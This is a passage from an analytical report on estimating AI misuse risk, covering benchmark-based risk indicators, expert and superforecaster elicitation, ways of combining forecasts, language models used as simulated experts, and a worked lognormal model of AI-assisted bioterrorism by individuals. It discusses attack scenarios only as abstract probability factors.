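- **Laboratory help.** In a randomised trial lasting three months, access to AI increases the share of science graduates who complete a demanding virology task by ten percentage points. This bears on L.
- **Planning help.** Graduates with access to AI spend two weeks on an attack plan, and judges appointed by the US national security community give the plans an average score of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study. This bears on O.
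- **Discovery help.** A similar panel judges that a virus design produced by an expert team could probably cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. This bears on E and D.

A threshold of this kind is easy to understand, but using the test result to estimate the factor still takes judgement. For laboratory help, Righetti adds the trial result directly to L, which rises from 1% to 11% for graduates. This is hard to reconcile with his estimate that only a third of real attackers would work for the full three months, as volunteers in the trial are supposed to. If AI added ten points to the chances of everyone who lasted at least three months, L would rise to about 4%. It could still reach 11% if people who worked for longer gained much more than ten points, or if early progress with an AI system persuaded more attackers to continue.

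Righetti leaves O unchanged for planning help, even when an AI system passes the test. He had already set O high because the few novices who can make a virus today are unusually able. Novices who succeed only with an AI system's help would be less able and make more mistakes, and he assumes that better planning advice roughly makes up for this. The argument is sensible, but no data show that the two effects are the same size.

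### Reading a factor off a benchmark

A single threshold gives a value for only one level of capability. To get a value for any level, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI use key risk indicators, which are measurable results tied to particular factors. These could include uplift trials or reports of real incidents, but for now the team uses benchmarks because anyone can run the same benchmark on each new model at low cost.

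Murray and colleagues look for benchmarks that researchers already accept as meaningful and whose tasks resemble the step in the attack. The best current models must also score well below the maximum. The team prefers a few realistic tasks to hundreds of multiple-choice questions, and avoids benchmarks that rely on another AI model to mark the answers, since replacing that model would make old and new scores hard to compare. It must also be possible to rank the tasks by difficulty, so that a model that can do a hard task can normally do the easier ones too.

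Some benchmarks come with a ranking of their tasks by difficulty. Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, gives the time the fastest human team took to solve each one. For benchmarks without such a measure, Murray and colleagues ask a language model to rank the tasks in three ways: by scoring each task separately, by repeatedly picking the easiest one left, and by repeatedly picking the hardest one left. They combine the rankings by giving each task points for its position in each, and the result agreed well with experts' own rankings.

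The team then selects about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, it asks experts to estimate the factor's value if that were the hardest task the model could solve. A model counts as solving a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The experts should also consider what else such a model could probably do, because attackers don't need to solve competition puzzles.

Suppose an invented benchmark has 50 ranked tasks, and the factor is an attacker's chance of completing one step of an attack. Without AI the chance is 10%. The experts give these answers:

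| Hardest task the model can solve | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Task 10 | 12% |
| Task 20 | 15% |
| Task 30 | 25% |
| Task 40 | 40% |
| Task 50 | 55% |

A new model can solve everything up to task 36, a level the experts weren't asked about. Task 36 is six tenths of the way from task 30 to task 40, so a straight line between the experts' answers for those two tasks gives 25% + 0.6 × 15 percentage points, or 34%. The result depends on how the analyst measures difficulty. If the fastest humans need two hours for task 30, three for task 36 and six for task 40, then task 36 is only a quarter of the way along in time, and the estimate falls to about 29%.

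Disagreement between experts can matter much more than the choice of scale. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that a criminal gang would successfully develop and deploy malware, starting from a baseline of 25% without AI. The experts put it at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks.

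The experts worked in two groups, which interpreted the same puzzles differently. One group reasoned that many gangs have limited skills, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware involves many connected problems, which an isolated puzzle does not test. After the organisers excluded two people who had misunderstood the question, the three remaining experts in the first group settled on 55% to 60% for the fourth of the five tasks, and the two in the second group settled on 33%. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their answer each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The pilot had too few people to show which interpretation is correct. But Murray and colleagues reasonably conclude that tests closer to the real task would settle the matter, while more puzzles of the same kind would not.

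### When models solve every task

A benchmark saturates when the best models score close to the maximum, so it can no longer distinguish between them. In the invented example, a model that can only just complete task 50 gets a value of 55%. A far more capable model next year would also get 55%, so the factor would stop rising in the risk model even if the real risk kept growing.

Starting with an unsaturated benchmark delays this problem only briefly. By late 2026, leading models had largely solved many benchmarks that were hard in 2025. An analyst could extend the curve past its last point, but the experts' answers give little guidance there. In the example, the last two steps each add 15 percentage points, which might suggest 70% for the next level. The true figure could equally stay near 55% if an AI model cannot help with the remaining obstacles.

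Switching to a harder benchmark means asking the experts again, which could take up to another month, and the new benchmark may not stay useful for much longer than the old one did. An uplift trial avoids the benchmark's ceiling as long as many participants still fail, but it is slower and more expensive. In the meantime, the analyst should ask the experts about the new model directly. The analyst should also treat the last value on the curve as a minimum, provided the experts judged the benchmark's relevance correctly.

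## Eliciting forecasts from experts and superforecasters

Records, trials and benchmarks narrow the plausible values of a factor, but a person still has to choose the number. The estimate therefore depends partly on whom the analyst asks and how the analyst words the questions and combines the answers.

### What each group knows

Domain experts know how attacks work and where they tend to fail. A virologist knows which laboratory steps beginners fail at, and a security analyst knows how ransomware gangs get paid. But few experts have made many scored forecasts, so it is hard to know whether events they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time. Superforecasters have track records, though mostly on short-range questions, and they may know too little about laboratories or computer networks to notice that a reference class is misleading.

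In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) expected superforecasters to make more accurate predictions and specialists to be better at identifying early warning signs. They also expected specialists to predict too many events that fit their own theories, and to be slow to notice when the world diverged from those theories.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. As *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes, 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about catastrophes. They began with private forecasts and then argued in teams, and the organisers paid cash prizes to people whose comments their teammates found most useful. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives these results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think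 about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024):

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI, before the debate | 6% | 0.5% |
| Human extinction caused by AI, after the debate | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts and superforecasters differed by about a factor of two on catastrophes and a factor of six on extinction, the rarer event. On AI, the debate cut the gap from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger doubts that persuasion explains even this narrowing, because news about AI safety may have reassured the experts at the same time.

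Some exchanges were unproductive. In one, an expert cited a philosopher's published estimate of the risk, and a superforecaster replied that an opinion was not evidence. People did change their forecasts when someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked, so discussion is more likely to help with a factor such as the number of active ransomware gangs than with a question that depends on whose general outlook to trust.

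Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### When more discussion does not help

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were domain experts recommended by staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups' forecasts does not show how common either view is.

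Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they moved so little.

The sceptics and the worried group also had fairly similar expectations about the next few years. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together, but one of the best would close only about one percentage point of the gap. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes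 slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

This is largely a disagreement about reference classes, and there is no agreed way to settle it. Misuse forecasts usually concern narrower events and shorter periods, so forecasters share more evidence. But the same problem could arise for factors with almost no track record, such as the share of people who would try to start an epidemic.

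Analysts should therefore report each group's answers separately. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that a decision be tested by making it once with each group's numbers. If a safeguard is worth its cost at a risk of 0.3% and also at 3%, a company can adopt it without knowing which group is right. If the safeguard is worth its cost at only one of those risks, the disagreement matters to the decision.

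### Delphi and IDEA

Most procedures for eliciting estimates are based on the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Experts read the same briefing and privately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates a summary without names, including the arguments for unusually high or low estimates. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates stop changing much. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to sway the rest.

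Three rounds of elicitation typically take three to four months. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of five nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years.

SaferAI uses a shorter variant of the Delphi method called the IDEA protocol, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts investigate the question and answer it alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then make a second private estimate, which the organisers aggregate. Unlike participants in a classic Delphi study, they talk to each other directly, and they don't have to reach a consensus. Not requiring consensus helps when the evidence is weak, because people who feel pressed to agree may narrow the range of answers without having learned anything.

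### Nine experts and a ransomware gang

SaferAI used IDEA to estimate how AI would change the risk of criminal gangs using ransomware to extort money from small companies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and the methods paper by Murray and colleagues together show how each step worked.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. This is a convenience sample, and people willing to give up weeks of their time may differ from those who declined, for example by being more worried about AI.

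Each expert's briefing contained the risk model, its baseline values, descriptions of the benchmark tasks, and background such as incident reports. A briefing stops people from wasting effort finding facts the organisers already have. It can also anchor them, because someone who has just read that a step succeeds half the time may hesitate to estimate 10%.

**Question wording.** A good question specifies the attacker, the target, the AI system's abilities and exactly what to average. The briefing for this study gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. A question about the ransom could therefore mean the average among victims who pay ($550,000) or the average over all successful attacks ($165,000). Lorenz and Fritz discovered the ambiguity when they reran the study with language models, most of which started from the lower figure. After they reworded the question,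 one model's answers came within 6% of the human median.

Many specialists have never expressed their beliefs as probabilities, so the organisers gave them forecasting advice and some simple calibration exercises. In a typical exercise, people answer factual questions with ranges they are 90% sure contain the true value. Someone whose ranges contain it only 60% of the time learns to make them wider.

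**Ranges before best guesses.** For each estimate, IDEA has four questions in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in your range?

The order is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The fourth answer lets the analyst compare ranges from different people. If one expert gives a range of 20% to 60% with 70% confidence, the analyst fits a curve with 70% of its probability between those values. The expert's 90% range will be wider.

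The model had ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI capability, so a complete set was 50 estimates. Each estimate included a range and a written reason. The experts first worked alone and in their own time. If they had talked beforehand, an early speaker's mistake could have spread to everyone.

**Discussion.** The experts then met in an online workshop run by superforecasters, who questioned their reasoning. SaferAI took its estimates from the experts and used the superforecasters to look for weak arguments. The protocol focuses the discussion on the factors with the most disagreement.

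After reading a summary of the discussion, the experts gave their second estimates privately. SaferAI combined these in a simulation that, on each run, picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that person's answers. This is better than averaging each factor across experts first, because it keeps together answers that came from one view of the world. Suppose one expert expects 20 attacks a year with a 5% chance of success, and another expects 100 attacks with a 25% chance. Multiplying each expert's own numbers gives 1 and 25 successful attacks, which average 13. Averaging each factor first gives 60 × 15%, or 9.

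### Where the nine disagreed

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

The experts' estimates varied more for quantities than for probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A step that already works half the time can at most double its success rate, whereas the number of attackers has no such limit, so one expert can expect twice as many and another fifty times as many. The experts may also have been more uncertain about the quantities. An AI system's performance on a hacking puzzle gives some evidence of whether it could help someone break into a network, but very little of how many people would take up crime because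 of it.

The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. Some of the nine were probably too sure of themselves, but this check cannot identify them, because an expert who confidently disagrees with everyone else may be right.

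Two sets of answers looked odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for all five capability levels, which might have been carelessness or a belief that AI would make no difference. Because only nine people took part, one person's misreading affects a ninth of the simulation's runs.

### Combining the answers

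The method of combining forecasts hardly matters when they are close together, but it matters a great deal when they differ by a factor of a hundred or more, as forecasts of rare disasters can. For example, five people estimating the chance that an attack will kill 100,000 people next year might answer 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

| Method | Combined probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
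| Median | 0.10% | 100 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.22% | 220 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.2% | 2,200 |

The median is the middle answer. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by five. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 10% becomes 1/9. The analyst then multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability:

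odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅)^(1/5), probability = odds/(1 + odds)

The largest and smallest results differ by a factor of 22, even though they combine the same forecasts. About 90% of the arithmetic mean comes from the person who said 10%. If that person switched to 1%, the arithmetic mean would fall to 0.43% and the geometric mean to 0.14%, while the median would not change. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers. If the most optimistic person said one in a million instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would drop to 0.09%, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

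The best way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. The median is useful if some of them may have misread the question. The geometric mean makes sense if they have similar evidence and their errors are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The arithmetic mean is better if they hold incompatible theories and any of them could be right. For example, if one of five forecasts is 10% and each is equally likely to be right, the overall risk is at least 2%, because there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 10%.

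For decisions about expected deaths, the arithmetic mean is therefore the safer default, provided the analyst first checks that the highest answer isn't a mistake. But a combined number can hide wide disagreement, so it should always appear alongside the individual answers. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups' medians were 20% and 0.12%. Their arithmetic mean is 10% and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%, neither of which is close to what the median member of either group believed.

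Published estimates also combine experts' forecasts in different ways. SaferAI shows experts the group's median during the discussion, but its final simulation uses each expert equally often, so its average result is the arithmetic mean of their totals. The headline figures from the 68-person survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* are medians, and the mean could be much higher than a median of 0.3%.

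### One in a thousand or one in ten thousand

All of these methods assume that the individual answers are informative, which is doubtful for very small probabilities. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, although the first implies ten times as many expected deaths. Experience seldom teaches the difference, because most people would never see either event happen. Over a 50-year career, an event with an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of happening at least once, and one with an annual chance of 1 in 10,000 has about a 0.5% chance.

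Surveying people about bioterrorism also distorts their answers, because it draws their attention to the threat. Karger and colleagues cite research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and otherwise tend to ignore them.

In a survey that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, several hundred members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. The researchers then showed the same people the probabilities of eight to ten unlikely events and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, a drop by a factor of 750,000.

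The second answer may be no better than the first. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, and they may have meant only that the risk was very low. At the time of the interview, the researchers had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, so nobody knew how far those groups' estimates would shift. A figure such as 0.1% from a single survey question could therefore be too high or too low by a large factor.

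Karger and colleagues propose several remedies. One is to split the question into steps, so that a forecaster estimates probabilities of 10%, 10% and 1% instead of estimating 1 in 10,000 directly. People understand probabilities in this range better, but errors compound when the estimates are multiplied. Another is to give forecasters a probability and ask for the matching quantity, such as the number of deaths that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded.

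They also recommend changing how organisers score forecasts. Most tournaments use the Brier score, which depends on the square of the error and, in the version they use, runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a 0.1% chance scores 1.996 and someone who gave it a 0.01% chance scores 1.9996, so the second forecaster is barely penalised for giving a probability ten times lower. A logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The two would then score −6.9 and −9.2, a substantial difference. But neither method can do much to distinguish the forecasters unless a disaster occurs, and for most misuse questions that may never happen.

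Researchers can get quicker feedback by testing their methods on questions whose answers are already roughly known. For example, they know roughly how often lightning kills people, so they can word that question in different ways and see which wording produces the most accurate answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that an experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, had found differences between methods, but had only a few hundred participants so far.

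Another idea is reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of strong forecasters each predict the other team's median answer. The organisers can score these predictions within days, even on a question about 2100. Each team has a reason to think carefully as long as it expects the other to do the same. The method cannot reveal a mistake that both teams share.

An easier check is to convert each answer into a count of people or events, as Righetti did with the survey answers on willingness to attack. Splitting the question and then checking the implied counts are probably the most useful methods for now, since neither requires waiting for a disaster.

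### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI used nine human experts for one of its nine cyber models. The full set needed thousands of estimates, so the team used a language model to simulate experts for the rest. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, participants gave the usual reasons for simulating experts: human experts are scarce and expensive, and few know both AI and the threat.

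SaferAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, five invented professional backgrounds. For each background, the model analysed a benchmark task, considered what an AI system capable of the task could contribute to an attack, and gave an estimate with a range. The team used only one round because a second did not noticeably improve the answers.

On the ransomware scenario, where human answers were available for comparison, the simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human experts'. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports an average difference of under 6% and a largest difference of no more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower than the human experts'. Because the factors are multiplied together, these gaps compounded, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk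 were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. As the hypothetical AI system improved, the human estimates of total risk became more uncertain, with a growing chance of extreme losses. The simulated estimates showed no such pattern and were sometimes lower for a more capable system, which makes no sense if that system can do everything the weaker one can.

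Ranges that are too narrow can bias the average as well as understate the uncertainty. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is at least $1 million, most likely $5 million and at most $100 million. The mean is about $20 million. If a simulated expert keeps the $5 million but narrows the range to between $3 million and $8 million, the mean falls to about $5 million, and AI appears to have cut the damage by three quarters. In two of SaferAI's nine risk models, current AI reduced the risk. The team gives two reasons: this narrowing, and the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

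The low estimates seem to depend on the model used. Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. When estimating quantities, GPT-5.1 stayed closer to the human baseline, while Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases at high levels of capability. They also reran SaferAI's earlier pilot on malware, in which two groups of human experts had given estimates that differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the more worried group, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the two groups disagreed so much.

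Changing a simulated expert's invented background affected its forecasts less than changing the model it ran on. In the first round, different backgrounds on the same model gave probabilities about 2.4 percentage points apart, while the same background on different models gave probabilities 4.8 points apart. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's views, the gap between backgrounds shrank to 0.5 points and the gap between models hardly changed, so five simulated experts running on one model are much closer to one independent opinion than to five.

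Lorenz and Fritz also had the models estimate AI systems' scores on hacking benchmarks, where the true scores were known. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 had average errors of about five percentage points, but across the benchmarks the ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. Newer models may do better. For now, simulated experts are good for finding ambiguous questions and quickly updating an estimate as new evidence arrives. An analyst who uses them for a final estimate should run several different models and still ask people about quantities and how wide the ranges should be.

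### Can a reviewer spot a bad estimate?

SaferAI had one cybersecurity expert check all the simulated estimates for implausible values. The only direct evidence on how well such reviews work comes from an experiment in which Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model. The reviewer objected to all three altered values.

They had raised the chance that the attackers could run their software on the victim's computers from 50% to 85%, but the reviewer suggested about 60%. They had also raised the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, which the reviewer called "a little high". They had cut the chance of collecting valuable data from 90% to 25%, and the reviewer argued that the obstacle behind this cut was weak. Each comment implied a value closer to the original.

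This result is encouraging but shows very little. A reviewer who spots only half of all altered values would catch three out of three one time in eight. The reviewer also knew beforehand that some values might be false, which would make anyone more suspicious. Murray and colleagues published only the comments on the altered values, so readers cannot tell how many genuine values the reviewer also thought were wrong. If the reviewer called most of those a little high too, two of the three catches would not show that the reviewer could tell altered values from genuine ones.

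## Combining the factors: a worked model of bioterrorism by individuals

Righetti's model of lone attackers is small enough to work through by hand. The calculation shows which assumptions raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05% when AI helps with laboratory work and planning. The published death tolls are medians, and the averages are several times higher.

### The risk without further help from AI

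The table uses Righetti's baseline values. His results table doesn't include the number of capable people or the annual chance for each group, so these figures are products of his rounded values.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L, laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| O, operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
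| Capable people (A × L × O) | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| R, attempts per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| E, escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.121% | 0.031% | 0.010% |

Of the 150,000 biologists, 30,000 could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and about 20,000 of those could also overcome the obstacles outside it. If 0.3 per million of these capable biologists try each year, the group makes one attempt about every 166 years. One attempt in five causes an epidemic, so the group's annual chance of causing one is 0.12%.

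The annual risks from the three groups add up to 0.16%, or one epidemic in about 600 years. Righetti's computer simulation gives 0.15%, with a 90% credible interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. Biologists with doctorates account for three quarters of the total risk, although they make up less than a thousandth of the people in the model. A biologist is about 50 times as likely as a science graduate to be capable of an attack, and a capable biologist is ten times as likely to try.

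The original labels the row for O as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". But where Righetti estimates this factor, he uses almost the same percentages for the share who succeed, and his results make sense only if O means that. Taking the label literally would give a baseline of 0.18%, close enough to the published 0.15% that the mistake is easy to miss. For the scenario with AI, it would give 2.7%, far above the published 1.05%.

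Righetti also gives inconsistent values of O for the two groups without doctorates. He uses 26% in his results, lists 33% in his summary table, and settles on 50% in his text. With 50%, the baseline would be 0.20% and the scenario with AI would be 2.0%, nearly double the figure in his results for that scenario.

### What produces the sevenfold rise

In the main AI scenario, a model has passed the thresholds for laboratory help and planning help, and nobody has added safeguards. Righetti changes L for all three groups and R for two of them:

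| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| R, attempts per million a year | 0.3 (unchanged) | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable people | 40,200 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% |

The total is 1.14% a year, or one epidemic in about 90 years, compared with 1.05% in the simulation. Science graduates now account for 60% of the risk, up from 19%, while the biologists' share falls from 74% to 21%.

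Raising one factor in a single chain raises the product by the same proportion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes the same point about a similar formula, but gives no values for the frequency or harm of biological attacks. Righetti's model has three chains, one for each group, so an elevenfold rise in the graduates' laboratory success multiplies only their chain, which accounts for a fifth of the baseline risk. The total rises about threefold.

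Making his changes one at a time shows where the rest of the increase comes from:

| Change | Annual chance after the change |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| Everyone else's rises to 1% | 0.57% |
| Biologists' rises to 40% | 0.69% |
| Willingness to try doubles in the two groups without doctorates | 1.14% |

Only the first change comes directly from the laboratory trial that defines the threshold. The others are Righetti's judgements about indirect effects. He reasons that an AI system good enough to teach graduates would also help biologists somewhat, and that more people would try if they knew their chances had improved. Both are plausible, but the rise in attempts accounts for almost half of the total increase in risk. Without it, the risk would rise to about 0.7%, a little more than four times the baseline.

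Doubling willingness adds 0.45 percentage points because the improvements in laboratory success have already made many more people capable. At baseline levels of skill, the same doubling would add only 0.04 percentage points. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the risk is due to skill and what share to intent, since the answer depends on which the analyst changes first.

The 11% figure for graduates is probably too high, because most attackers would give up before three months. Using 4% instead would lower the scenario's total to 0.70%, or to 0.47% if willingness also stayed the same. The risk would still roughly triple under these more cautious assumptions.

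### Drawing the factors at random

Multiplying one value for each factor gives a single estimate but doesn't show how wrong it might be. Each run of Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for every factor from its distribution, multiplies the values within each group and adds up the groups. One run might draw 100,000 biologists, a 30% chance of laboratory success, a 60% chance of operational success, one attempt per million and a 15% chance of escalation. The biologists' annual chance on that run would be 0.27%, more than twice the figure in the baseline table.

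Righetti ran the simulation 100,000 times. With the results sorted from lowest to highest, the median is the middle value, and the 90% credible interval runs from about the 5,000th result to the 95,000th. The simulation contains no evidence beyond the distributions he chose, so more runs would not correct a wrong range for R.

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) uses random draws to decide whether each simulated attack attempt succeeds, whereas Righetti's draws represent his uncertainty about how often attempts succeed. The method breaks an AI model's instructions for an attack into steps, predicts each step's chance of working, and simulates many attempts to follow them. It then weights each success by casualties estimated from historical data.

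The MOCET paper also has a cumulative score, which takes its frequency of attacks from the 30 mass murders recorded in 2017. Righetti's values for R, applied to everybody in his three groups whether or not they could succeed, imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide. The choice of frequency alone would change the estimated harm more than tenfold.

Righetti's estimates of many factors could be several times too high or too low, so he mostly uses lognormal distributions. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve, which makes it as likely to be more than three times its median as less than a third of it. Its distribution has a long upper tail, since values can approach zero but have no maximum. A factor such as L cannot exceed 100%, so for factors of this kind he uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1.

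### Why the model gives 2,000 deaths and not 4,000

Righetti puts the average death toll of an epidemic at 2.5 million, with a 90% interval from 0.1 million to 10 million. Multiplying 2.5 million by the 0.16% baseline gives about 4,000 expected deaths a year, but his published figure is 2,000.

The difference comes from mixing two kinds of average. For a lognormal distribution, the ends of the 90% interval determine both the median and the mean:

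median = √(low × high)

σ = ln(high/low)/3.29

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and the middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide. For an interval from 0.1 million to 10 million, σ is 1.4, the median is 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million. Righetti's 2.5 million is therefore close to the mean and well above the median.

If the published death tolls are medians, using the median for D should come closer to them than using his printed central value. It does in all three of his scenarios. The third adds discovery help, for which he raises E to 30% and D to 10 million, with an interval from 0.1 million to 100 million. Apart from the published figures, these death tolls are recalculations from his printed values:

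| Scenario | Using the printed value of D | Using the median of D | Published expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4,100 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Laboratory and planning help | 28,000 | 11,000 | 14,000 |
| The same, plus discovery help | 170,000 | 54,000 | 52,000 |

The headline figures are almost certainly medians, and the published intervals also support this reading. The baseline interval runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year, and a lognormal distribution with those ends has a median of about 2,300.

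The same distinction may explain two of the three values for O. A lognormal distribution with Righetti's interval of 10% to 70% has a median of 26% and a mean of 32%. His results table may give one and his summary table the other.

The mean is a better average than the median for decisions about expected deaths, as it is when combining experts' forecasts. A lognormal distribution with Righetti's baseline interval has a mean about four times its median, which would raise the baseline from 2,000 expected deaths a year to roughly 8,000. The same calculation raises the figure with laboratory and planning help from 14,000 to about 58,000. The marginal risk would then be around 50,000 deaths a year instead of the 12,000 he reports. The sevenfold increase hardly changes, because both figures grow by about the same factor. His annual chance of an epidemic is also a median, and its baseline mean would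 be about 0.35%.

Even 8,000 may be too low, because the published intervals for expected deaths look too narrow. With discovery help, the top of the interval for D is 1,000 times the bottom. Multiplying D by other uncertain factors should widen that range, but the top of the interval for expected deaths is only about 250 times the bottom. The simulation probably used a narrower distribution for deaths than the one in the report. Multiplying the means of every factor's printed interval instead gives a baseline of about 15,000 deaths a year.

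The means depend heavily on the most extreme outcomes, where the evidence is weakest. In the baseline distribution for D, the worst 5% of epidemics account for about 40% of the mean. Righetti's instructions to reviewers include a similar example, in which ruling out death tolls above 10 million lowers the average from 2.7 million to 1.7 million. A median avoids this sensitivity, but it ignores how bad the worst outcomes could be. It would be better to publish both the mean and the median, and to state how much of the mean comes from the tail.

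### Which uncertainties matter most

Righetti attributes the width of his baseline intervals mainly to the biologists' willingness to attack and the chance of an exceptionally deadly epidemic. His published ranges support this. If the factors are lognormal and independent, R accounts for about 60% of the uncertainty in the biologists' annual chance of causing an epidemic, measured as variance on a logarithmic scale, and A and L account for about 15% each.

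The 90% interval for biologists' annual chance now extends by a factor of 19 above and below the median. A perfect experiment that revealed exactly what share of them could make a virus would reduce that factor only to 15, while learning the exact value of R would reduce it to 6. Better laboratory trials therefore can't do much to narrow the estimate of the risk. They are more useful for estimating how much AI changes the risk, because an error in R that affects every group equally changes the baseline and the scenario by the same proportion.

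Errors that affect only one group do change the comparison, because the sevenfold increase depends on how much of the risk already comes from experts who need little help. If biologists with doctorates were no more willing to attack than other graduates, the baseline would fall to 0.05% a year, but the scenario with AI would fall only to 0.92%, a seventeenfold increase.

Righetti also varied the graduates' factors while leaving everything else at baseline. When he raised their laboratory success to 10%, median expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he instead raised their willingness to one attempt per million, about 33 times his estimate, median expected deaths stayed below 33,000. When he made both changes, the median exceeded 100,000.

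That combination is more likely than if skill and willingness were unrelated. People may be more willing to try something that seems achievable, so if laboratory work is easier than Righetti thinks, attempts may also be more common than he thinks. Factors are correlated when learning that one is higher than expected should change the estimate of another. Drawing skill and willingness independently makes the extreme results too rare.

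For two lognormal factors with a correlation of ρ, the spread of the product is

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

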